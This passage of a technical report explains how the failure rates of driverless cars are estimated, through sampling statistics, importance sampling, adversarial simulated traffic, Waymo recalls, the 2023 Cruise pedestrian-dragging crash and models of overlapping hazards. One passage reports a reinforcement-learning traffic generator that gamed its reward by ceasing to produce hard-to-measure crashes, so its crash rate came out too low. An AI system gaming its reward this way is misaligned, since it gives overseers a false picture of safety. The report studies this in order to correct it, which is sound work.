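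Li and colleagues' method also allows for a developer who checks the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low, which will sometimes happen by chance. In simplified form, the method keeps a score that starts at 1. To test whether a session still has at least a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new kind of failure, the developer might multiply the score by 1.05 after each session without one and by 0.55 after each session with one. If the chance is exactly 10 per cent, these factors average 1, and if it is higher they average less. In either case, the score has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the developer can stop with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 10 per cent, however many times they have checked. A run of 62 sessions without a new kind of failure would be enough.

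The guarantee does not cover how severe failures are. An agent that deletes a customer's database and one that formats a file badly each add one failure to the count. Li and colleagues say that no method based on sampling can establish an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. The guarantee also assumes that the only change to the system during testing is that fixes remove failures, so it would not hold if a fix created new ones.

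### Whether a known situation stays fixed

All these calculations are less reassuring if fixes often fail. Waymo's recalls are useful evidence on whether they do, because each one shows that the company knew about a situation by a certain date.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones on freeways. The incidents happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive.

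In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars after some entered closed freeway lanes. The recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate incident, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

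These incidents were too frequent to fit the heavy tail. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week and had eleven incidents in 40 days, or roughly one per 2 million miles. Find-and-fix should quickly remove a situation that causes trouble twice a week. Either the repairs after June did not work well enough, or the autumn closures differed from the spring ones in ways that affected the software. In the second case, "closed freeway lane" covers many kinds of situation, and each needs its own fix. The incident count alone is not enough to show which explanation is right. Determining whether the failure rate per closure rose or fell between spring and autumn would also require the number of closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

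Stopping for school buses is another known situation. According to NHTSA's recall filing, the software was defective until the release of 5 November 2025. Almost five months later, a WIRED headline said that a school district had tried to help train Waymos to stop for school buses and that "It Didn't Work". Koopman cites the article as evidence that retraining can fail. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained network handles everything from camera images to steering, making it hard for engineers to work out which new examples would correct an unwanted behavior. He doesn't say how many school buses the cars passed before and after the training, so his example doesn't show whether the failures became less frequent.

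Waymo issued its other November recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to by hand. Rivers reports that the company had fixed one of the two November problems with software before it filed the notice. That must be the problem with hand signals, since the problem with closed lanes still had no permanent remedy. It is too early to know whether the fix will last.

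If each attempted fix works with probability q, the remaining failure rate in the earlier formula becomes Σ λᵢ exp(−qλᵢN). For system A, which has only ten situations, 37 per cent of the failure rate remains after 100 million miles if one attempt in ten works, compared with 0.005 per cent if every attempt works. A car with few problems can therefore stay unsafe for a long time if its developer cannot reliably fix them.

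Waymo has responded to the closed-lane incidents by keeping its cars off freeways for now, much as it kept them away from roads likely to flood. This prevents further incidents, but the cars also no longer encounter closed freeway lanes, so their public driving cannot show whether a new fix works until Waymo lets them back on.

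## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can send a driving program past a closed freeway lane thousands of times without putting anyone at risk, and the developer can repeat the same closure after every fix. Developers would also like to use simulation to estimate the failure rate, because measuring the rate of deaths on real roads would take hundreds of millions of miles. But if hazards are as rare in simulation as on the road, simulated traffic is nearly as uneventful as real traffic, and it takes time to compute.

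### Why plain random simulation is slow

The simplest approach, which statisticians call crude Monte Carlo, is to draw situations at random with the frequencies they have on the road, run the program in each one, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the program fails with probability p per run, n runs produce np failures on average. As with RAND's count of deaths, the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, and one standard error is

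1/√(np).

An error of 10 per cent requires np = 100, or about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs, and an error of 5 per cent takes 400 million. Making the car ten times safer multiplies both run counts by ten.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a simulated car drove 400 metres of two-lane highway in each run and crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million runs. Estimating this rate to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence took 190 million runs, or about 47 million miles, which would contain only about 30 crashes.

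### Importance sampling

The developer can instead simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Keep p(x) and f(x) from the formula for the probability of failure on demand, and let q(x) be the frequency the tester chooses for situation x in the simulation. Then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The left side is the failure probability the tester wants to estimate. The right side is an average over runs drawn with the artificial frequencies, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

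Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the program crashes in 1 per cent of these cut-ins and never otherwise. The true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The tester puts a sharp cut-in into half of the runs.

| Situation | Natural frequency p(x) | Test frequency q(x) | Weight p(x)/q(x) | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1% |
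| Anything else | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0 |

In 20,000 runs, the program meets about 10,000 cut-ins and crashes about 100 times. The raw crash rate of 0.5 per cent applies only to the artificial traffic. Weighting each crash by 0.0002 gives the correct estimate, 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001. Because this estimate is based on 100 crashes, its error is about 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

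Suppose the program has a second weakness that the tester does not know about. On one trip in 100,000 another driver runs a red light, and the program hits that driver's car 40 per cent of the time. The true crash probability is now five in a million. Half of the test runs still contain ordinary traffic, where red-light runners can appear, but 20,000 runs produce only 0.04 crashes with them on average, so there is a 96 per cent chance that the tester sees none. In that case the estimate is still about one in a million, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, and nothing in the results shows that the true figure is five times higher.

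In the other 4 per cent of cases, the tester usually sees one red-light crash. Its weight is about 2, so it adds 2/20,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 100 in a million, or twenty times the true value. Over many repetitions of the whole test, the frequent low estimates and the occasional very high ones average out to the true value, which makes the method unbiased. Feng and colleagues state that this requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can happen. This example meets that condition, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low.

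Another approach, importance splitting, does not require the tester to choose q(x). The simulator runs ordinary traffic until a run gets part of the way to a crash, for example when the gap to the next car falls below 20 metres. It then makes many copies of the simulation at that point, lets each continue at random, and repeats the process at the next threshold. If a one-in-a-million crash consists of three steps that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, about 90,000 runs can achieve the 10 per cent error in the ideal case. The method works less well for failures without a gradual approach, because a car that misreads a sign may be about to crash without having crossed any threshold.

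### The curse of rarity

Whole trips are harder to sample than single cut-ins. A simulated driver makes a new choice every tenth of a second, and a trip's weight is the product of one ratio for each choice. Suppose the simulated traffic differs only slightly from real traffic, so that each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The number of runs needed grows with the average squared weight, which is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, after 100 choices. After 1,000 choices, which ten drivers make in ten seconds, it is about 21,000. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) say this exponential growth is why most importance-sampling tests of driverless cars had covered only simple scenes.

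*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) defines the curse as the problem that the events of interest are so rare, in surroundings with so many variables, that most of the available data contains very little information about them. Liu and Feng also argue that whether the distribution of these events has a long tail does not matter. This is correct for plain simulation. Systems A and B in the previous section both fail once per million miles, and measuring either rate takes the same number of runs. Importance sampling is different, because the tester has to know of ten dangerous situations for system A and ten thousand for system B.

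Rarity also makes it hard for a network to learn how to avoid crashes. In training, a computer takes a batch of examples, works out how the network's weights should change for each one, and applies the average change. If one example in a million is informative about crashes, about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 examples will contain an informative one. The other batches contribute noise. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of this average is at least a million times what it would be if the computer kept only the contributions of the informative examples.

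Developers can show a network its rare examples more often. Liu and Feng report that such methods usually work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to one, but in safety-critical driving data the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The shortage gets worse as the car improves, because a better car produces fewer of the events it could learn from. According to the 2022 version of their paper, the network needs near misses as well as crashes, because near misses contain the actions that avoided a crash.

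### Training the traffic to test the car

Feng and colleagues tried to overcome both the rarity of failures and the large number of variables. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, to control the traffic around the car under test.

At each moment the simulator picks the vehicle that most threatens the car, and the network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sharp cut-in. The other vehicles behave as people do in recorded data, so their ratios are exactly 1 and do not affect the weight of the trip.

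The reward is based on the variance of the estimate, so the network learns to make the crash rate easy to measure rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. Training uses only the moments when another driver's action could affect the chance of a crash, which is why the method's name includes "dense". In a separate experiment that aimed to maximise crashes, this filter discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps. A network trained on all the steps made no progress.

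One version of Feng and colleagues' system learned only from traffic it generated itself, and it underestimated the crash rate. Crashes with large weights lowered the reward, so the network could increase its reward by no longer producing these hard-to-measure crashes. It then had no data that could reveal the error. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the training data from traffic with a fixed 1 per cent chance of a hostile manoeuvre.

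| Test | Runs needed with natural traffic | Runs needed with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It drove on tracks without other traffic, including Mcity, the University of Michigan's artificial town, while a computer sent it the positions of simulated vehicles by radio.

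Feng and colleagues say their method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The evidence for the lower figure is good. On the 400-metre highway, they ran 234 million trips with natural traffic and 3 million with trained traffic. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, and after weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the test's precision. The higher figure comes only from the tracks, where they replaced their realistic driver models with simpler ones because even 10,000 laps would have been too much work for a university group. They calculated the 25 million laps used for comparison rather than driving them.

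### From method to safety test

The same group has since built the method into a proposed two-stage test for independent assessors, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test, with set tasks such as responding when another vehicle cuts in. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car into simulated town traffic and estimates its crash rate by importance sampling.

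For the second stage, simulated people have to make mistakes at realistic rates. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues then adjust the chances of different kinds of human error, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the mix in the crash records.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, passed 6 of 14 tasks. It hit nobody in 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, each run three times, but it collided in 79 per cent of runs in which someone crossed elsewhere. Over about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

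This crash rate was easy to measure because it was high. At one crash per 330 miles, plain simulation would collect 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. A car that crashed as rarely as human drivers would need 33 million miles to produce as many, and the speed-up becomes essential only at such low crash rates.

The failures themselves were more useful to Autoware's developers. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the program sometimes planned a new path and then froze. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. The program also proceeded when it had the right of way, even if other drivers were clearly not going to stop. At one green light, it stopped for a car on the cross street because its predictions did not account for that car's red light.

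The simulator chooses hostile manoeuvres by estimating how likely they are to cause a crash, using a model of a human driver in place of the car. This is sensible when the tester knows nothing about the car's software, but it favours situations that people find dangerous. A car may fail in situations that a person would handle easily, and the simulator presents those no more often than ordinary traffic would. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90 per cent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds for severe crashes too, the human model could be a poor guide to where they occur.

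### Finding a failure, estimating its probability and ruling out others

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three uses of simulation: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Success at one does not imply success at the others, and showing that no failures remain is harder than any of them.

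Adversarial search looks for failures by repeatedly varying a scenario and keeping changes that bring the car being tested closer to a crash. In Feng and colleagues' crash-maximising experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points whenever the car crashed. In one result, three vehicles boxed the car in. Such a crash may be worth studying, but the search does not estimate how often three drivers would do this, and even a perfect driver might not have escaped.

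*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that these search methods also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one, and leave the rest unexplored. A developer who fixes that failure and searches again will find the next, but a search that finds no failures may have explored the wrong scenarios.

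Language models can supply more varied scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one model writes scenarios from a description of the system, its requirements and its surroundings, and a second model criticises them. A simulator runs the improved versions, and the results determine whether the next batch resembles the scenarios that caused problems or differs from earlier ones. Hodge and colleagues report that this method finds edge cases and hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods they tested.

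Generated scenarios cannot produce a failure rate by themselves, because weighting each failure requires both p(x) and q(x), and nobody knows how often a particular scenario occurs in the world or how likely the language model was to write it. If 30 of 100 generated scenarios cause a failure, the 30 per cent depends as much on which scenarios the model wrote as on how the car drives. The scenarios can still improve an estimate. If one of them had contained a red-light runner, the tester in the earlier example could have looked up how often drivers run red lights and included a red-light runner in half of the next test runs.

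Finding failures also requires less simulator accuracy than estimating their frequency. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulation revealed bugs in a robot's navigation system. An engineer can confirm such a bug by reproducing it on a track, even if its frequency in the simulation was wrong.

A tester can use plain random runs to set an upper limit on the probability of further failures. By the 3/n rule, 3 million such runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below one in a million per run, but only for the situations in the simulator and at the frequencies it uses. Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim from far fewer runs with their Behavioral Competency Test. The test describes each cut-in by the gap and the difference in speed, and covers 36 combinations three times each. If a car avoids a collision every time, they conclude that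 it has the skill to handle cut-ins "at a quantifiable confidence level", which they set at 95 per cent.

That confidence depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that the range of similar cases is narrower when the task is harder. The roundabout bug is a reason to doubt this, because it appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Autoware could have passed many nearby cases without triggering it. The assumption is more plausible for a smooth response such as braking than for a program that switches from one plan to another.

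Engineers can prove that some systems have no failures of a given kind, but they need access to the systems' internals. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) contrasts such proofs with black-box testing, which can also cover systems with neural networks. A proof holds only if its assumptions about the system's surroundings are true, and Liu and Feng consider these difficult to verify for every rare event on the road.

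### Whether simulated rates carry over to the road

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same average as plain simulation would give. Importance sampling reaches an estimate faster, but if the simulator differs from the road, it doesn't correct the resulting error. Liu and colleagues name simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people as the two main sources of this difference.

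They avoided the sensor problem by leaving out perception and giving Autoware the true positions of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, both in the simulation and in the track laps with simulated traffic. The rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles therefore includes no crash in which the cameras missed a pedestrian, and the complete car would probably do worse. Liu and colleagues suggest adding software that generates artificial sensor data. The tester would then have to show that a network responds to artificial rain as it does to real rain, which is difficult because tiny changes to an image can mislead the network.

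The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the observed rate of 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. However, the simulated drivers' errors had been adjusted to reproduce crash statistics, so the match mainly shows that the adjustment worked. A better test would compare the simulator with a city whose records were not used in the adjustment.

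The comparison also covers people driving among other people. Drivers may react differently to a car that brakes early or waits for no visible reason, as Autoware usually did at the crosswalk, where it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, so a simulator that misjudged how closely people follow such a car could be badly wrong about its injury rate, even if it were right about human crashes.

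The natural frequencies can also be wrong. If sharp cut-ins happen on one trip in 3,000 rather than one in 10,000, the true crash probability in the earlier example is 3.3 times the estimate. More runs will not reveal this error, because the 10 per cent figure covers only chance variation in the simulation. Cut-ins are much easier to count than crashes, however. Liu and colleagues took 11,701 of them from a public set of driving recordings, and such data stays useful when the car's software changes.

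It is harder to estimate how often rare environmental conditions occur. Feng and colleagues refer to a scheme that describes driving scenarios in six layers, but focus on two, road geometry and moving objects. They say the method could include weather, which is in another layer, with enough data. But even a very large set of recordings may not include a flood deep enough to carry a car away, and a simulator without floods gives them a probability of zero. Weather and river records could supply a rough frequency for floods, but not for unusual combinations of conditions that nobody records.

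Liu and colleagues also had Autoware drive the Lincoln for several laps of the real Mcity. They saw a variety of crashes, which they describe as consistent with the simulation. In one, a simulated driver ran a red light and the Lincoln braked too late. The laps tested the real car's brakes and steering, but they provide little evidence about a crash rate on public roads because the other vehicles were simulated and the car did not have to detect them.

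A developer could test its simulator more stringently by publishing a simulated injury rate for a new city before its cars start driving there, then comparing it with the actual rate. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to determine its overall injury rate to within about 15 per cent, so a fleet of that size could detect a prediction that was off by half. Checking a predicted death rate this way would take as many road miles as measuring the death rate directly.

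## Reliability when several hazards occur together

A failure rate calculated from tests of one hazard at a time can be far too low, even if the result for each hazard is accurate. For example, a driverless car might brake well in heavy rain and steer well around a stalled lorry, but hit a stalled lorry in heavy rain because rain makes it harder to detect the lorry and to stop. Testing each hazard separately doesn't show how often the two occur together or how often the car fails when they do, and engineers need both figures to include this case in the failure rate.

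### How hazards come to coincide

Some hazards coincide by chance. A low sun might dazzle a car's cameras just as a dog runs into the road. Neither affects the other, so an engineer can calculate how often they coincide from how often each occurs and how long it lasts.

In other cases one hazard triggers another, as when a ladder falls off a van and the driver behind swerves into the next lane. Such swerves may be rare overall but follow most fallen ladders, so the engineer needs the probability of a swerve given that a ladder has fallen. This may be thousands of times higher than the probability of a swerve at an ordinary moment.

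Hazards can also share a cause without causing each other. A storm may flood an underpass and cut power to the traffic lights beyond it. Koopman and Widen ask what robotaxis would do if an earthquake disrupted both traffic lights and communications. They mention a smaller case in which many robotaxis stopped in the street, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the phone network.

The difference affects the remedy. Removing the ladder quickly prevents the swerve, but pumping out the underpass does not restore the traffic lights. In an incident log, however, both cases appear as two hazards that occur together more often than chance would explain. Someone has to investigate individual events to tell the two cases apart.

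Safety standards for cars pay little attention to hazards that occur together. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers usually list hazards and reduce the risk from each one to an acceptable level. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to examine how unrelated hazards affect each other or to calculate the total risk. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks, which would show when many small risks add up to a large one. But the sum leaves out the added risk from a combination of hazards, such as rain and a stalled lorry, unless someone has listed that combination separately.

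### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The timings below come mainly from Cruise's (2024) report to the California Public Utilities Commission, which includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

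| Seconds before or after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's software predicts paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could end in a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
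| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops again, about 20 feet further on |

She survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan hit her. Its software checked whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. The danger came from the two together, since neither was a hazard to the robotaxi on its own.

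Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if its software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in the lane. A human driver could not have reacted in time, because Exponent allows 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a driver to respond to an expected hazard and two to three seconds for an unexpected one at night. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, stresses that it was physically possible for the robotaxi to stop, but once she had landed in the lane it would have had to react instantly.

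The Nissan's impact gave a much earlier warning. The robotaxi was then roughly 75 feet from where it later hit the pedestrian, and it needed about 21.5 feet to stop. These distances are hard to reconcile with the statement in Exponent's summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Koopman also objects that the robotaxi had earlier more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk.

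After the robotaxi hit her, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, had a clear view only of a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the software tried to pull over into the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place and drove on.

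The robotaxi stopped the second time because the woman's body made its wheels slip, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, and considered the interactions too complex to assign it a single root cause. Koopman attributes the crash to what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies, rather than to broken parts.

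### Whether separate tests would have revealed the problem

Suppose Cruise had tested the misread impact and the map error separately, with the car already in the outermost lane. Based on Exponent's account of the software, the car would probably have behaved as follows.

| | Map correct | Lane edge mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Impact read as frontal | Stays where it is | Stays where it is |
| Impact misread as a side impact | Stays where it is | Drives on |

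Either error alone is harmless here. A tester who watched only the car's movements would have passed it in both single-error tests, but one who also checked how the software classified the impact would have noticed the misreading.

A test with a dummy lying in an inner lane might have revealed the danger without a map error or the Nissan. In that lane, a car that classified the collision as a side impact would head for the kerb however accurate its map was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the condition in similar terms, as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The defect that Cruise then fixed was simple to describe, even though the whole sequence of events was extraordinary.

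The test would have had to continue after the impact to show what the software did next. But the result of a collision-avoidance test is known once the car hits the dummy, so testers have little reason to keep the software running.

Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrases "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. A person lying on the road is an ordinary result of a crash, though nobody would have written this exact sequence into a test plan or could fairly be expected to. The start of the sequence may not have been very unusual either. When NHTSA investigated Cruise that October, it identified two public reports of the company's cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

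After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often the problem could recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so on this estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5 and 40 per cent.

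Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles. If every such Cruise collision had caused a serious injury, this one defect would have caused serious crashes at between a twentieth and a half of the human rate, which is a large share for an event that Cruise's chief executive called "extremely rare".

Cruise's software update would have kept the car still on 2 October. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests a broader safeguard, in which a car that has hit a pedestrian waits for remote confirmation before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. This rule would also cover combinations of hazards that nobody has listed, because it depends only on the car having hit something that might be a person. However, a waiting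 car blocks traffic, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars.

### A model with one hazard at a time

The table of harmless and harmful combinations contains no probabilities. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that supplies some. The model assumes that an accident requires a hazard on the road and a failure in the car at about the same time.

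The modelled car is always in one of six states: normal driving, a false alarm, a recognised hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard recognised late, or an accident. Hazards begin at random intervals. The car either recognises a hazard at once or overlooks it at first, in which case it usually recognises it late. The car then returns to normal driving or has an accident, and the model stops at the first accident.

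Popov and colleagues estimated how often hazards occur from highD, a set of more than 100 hours of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They counted a hazard whenever two vehicles travelling at 100 to 130 km/h would be less than five seconds from colliding if the one in front braked gently and the one behind sped up. Hazards defined this way are part of ordinary driving, each lasting about 4 seconds and beginning about 18 seconds after the previous one ends. To estimate how long a detector misses an object, they ran a lidar-based detector on recordings released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They had no data on how often a missed hazard leads to an accident, so they assumed a range of values.

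The main results can be reproduced by hand. The rates in the model are 197.4 per hour for a hazard beginning and 856.3 per hour for one ending, so a full cycle takes

1/197.4 + 1/856.3 ≈ 0.00623 hours.

This gives about 160 hazards an hour, or 1.46 million in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it overlooks 146 in that time. With the lower of the assumed values, about one in 10,000 hazards recognised late ends in an accident, and one in 100,000 overlooked hazards leads directly to an accident. Each overlooked hazard therefore has a chance of about 0.00011 of ending in an accident, and 146 of them produce 0.016 accidents on average.

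The car can also recognise a hazard but respond badly. If this causes an accident once in every million recognised hazards, the expected number of accidents is 1.46, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1.46), or 77 per cent.

| Weakness | Expected accidents in 9,100 hours | Chance of an accident, by hand | Chance reported by Popov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | 0.016 | 1.6% | almost 2% |
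| Overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 8% |
| Mishandles 1 recognised hazard in a million | 1.46 | 77% | above 80% |

Popov and colleagues set a target of one severe accident per 100,000 hours, based on human drivers. A car that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 meets this target, with about one accident every 570,000 hours. But a car that mishandles one in a million of the hazards it recognises has an accident about every 6,200 hours, roughly 16 times the target rate. To meet the target, it could mishandle no more than one recognised hazard in 16 million.

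They conclude that the car's response to recognised hazards must be extremely reliable, and that this response has a very significant effect on safety. The need for such reliability follows from the number of hazards. The comparison with perception depends on their assumption that the car overlooks very few hazards. They cite an estimate that current detectors miss one hazard in 100. At that rate, the model gives about 1.6 accidents in 9,100 hours, which makes overlooking hazards as dangerous as mishandling them.

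Popov and colleagues also found that it made no visible difference whether the car overlooked a hazard for 0.8 seconds or for 3.2. This mostly reflects how their model works, since it gives an overlooked hazard the same chance of ending in an accident however long it is overlooked. On a real motorway, a car that fails to detect braking traffic for three seconds is in much greater danger than one that detects it within one second.

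The model also requires each hazard to end before another can begin. It could represent the Nissan's impact as a hazard that the robotaxi overlooked, but not the pull-over, because by then the robotaxi would already be in the accident state.

### How often two hazards overlap

Suppose a car meets a downpour 0.01 times per hour, and each downpour lasts 0.1 hour (six minutes). It also meets a stalled vehicle in its lane 0.001 times per hour, and takes 0.01 hour (36 seconds) to get past each one.

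Write λ₁ for the rate of downpours and τ₁ for their average duration, and λ₂ and τ₂ for the same quantities for stalled vehicles. It is raining hard for a fraction λ₁τ₁ of the time. If the two hazards are independent, stalled vehicles appear during downpours at a rate of λ₂ × λ₁τ₁. The order can also be reversed, with a downpour starting while the car is passing a stalled vehicle, which happens at a rate of λ₁ × λ₂τ₂. Overlaps therefore begin at a rate of about

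λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂).

The formula holds when each hazard is present only a small part of the time. Here it gives 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.11 = 0.0000011 overlaps per hour, or about one every 900,000 hours.

But heavy rain causes breakdowns and crashes. If a tenth of the stalled vehicles appear during downpours, overlaps begin at a rate of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. That is about 90 times as often as before, although the car meets downpours and stalled vehicles at the same rates.

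An autonomous car might fail in one in 10,000 downpours and one in 10,000 encounters with a stalled vehicle, but in one in ten encounters with a stalled vehicle during a downpour.

| Source of failure | Failures per million hours if the hazards are independent | Failures per million hours if a tenth of stalled vehicles appear in downpours |
|---|---|---|
| Downpour alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stalled vehicle alone | 0.1 | 0.09 |
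| Both together | 0.11 | 10 |
| Total | 1.2 | 11.1 |

Dependence between the two hazards raises the total failure rate about ninefold. Failures when both hazards occur together make up 9 per cent of all failures if the hazards are independent and 90 per cent if they are dependent. Testing each hazard alone and adding the results would give 1.1 failures per million hours in either case.

The error of assuming that hazards occur independently is easy to correct if someone looks for it. If stalled vehicles and downpours were independent, a car would meet about one in 1,000 stalled vehicles during a downpour, so finding five among the first 50 would be strong evidence against independence. One car would need 50,000 hours to meet 50 stalled vehicles, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week at 15 mph would meet that many in less than two days. Staged tests can be used to estimate the chance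 of failure when both hazards are present. If that chance is one in ten, a hundred runs would produce about ten failures, enough for a rough estimate.

The difficulty is the number of possible pairs. Suppose there are 100 independent hazards, each occurring 0.001 times per hour and lasting 0.01 hour. They form 4,950 pairs. By the overlap formula, a given pair overlaps on average once in 50 million hours, but some pair overlaps about once in 10,000 hours. The same fleet would have about 26 overlaps a week, nearly all of different pairs, while any particular pair would overlap once every three or four years on average. Combinations of common hazards can thus form their own heavy tail.

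### Covering combinations with tests

Software testers have long used pairwise testing to deal with large numbers of combinations. They choose a small set of tests in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. For four factors with three values each, testing every combination would take 3⁴ = 81 tests, but nine can cover every pair of values.

| Test | Weather | Light | Ahead of the car | Road |
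|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Pedestrian | Straight |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Cyclist | Bend |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Stalled lorry | Junction |
| 4 | Rain | Day | Cyclist | Junction |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Stalled lorry | Straight |
| 6 | Rain | Night | Pedestrian | Bend |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Stalled lorry | Bend |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | Pedestrian | Junction |
| 9 | Fog | Night | Cyclist | Straight |

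Four factors with three values each form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. Each test covers six of these, so the minimum is nine tests. Test 5 combines rain with a stalled lorry, but no test combines both with night. The nine tests cover only a third of the three-value combinations, and covering all of them takes 27 tests.

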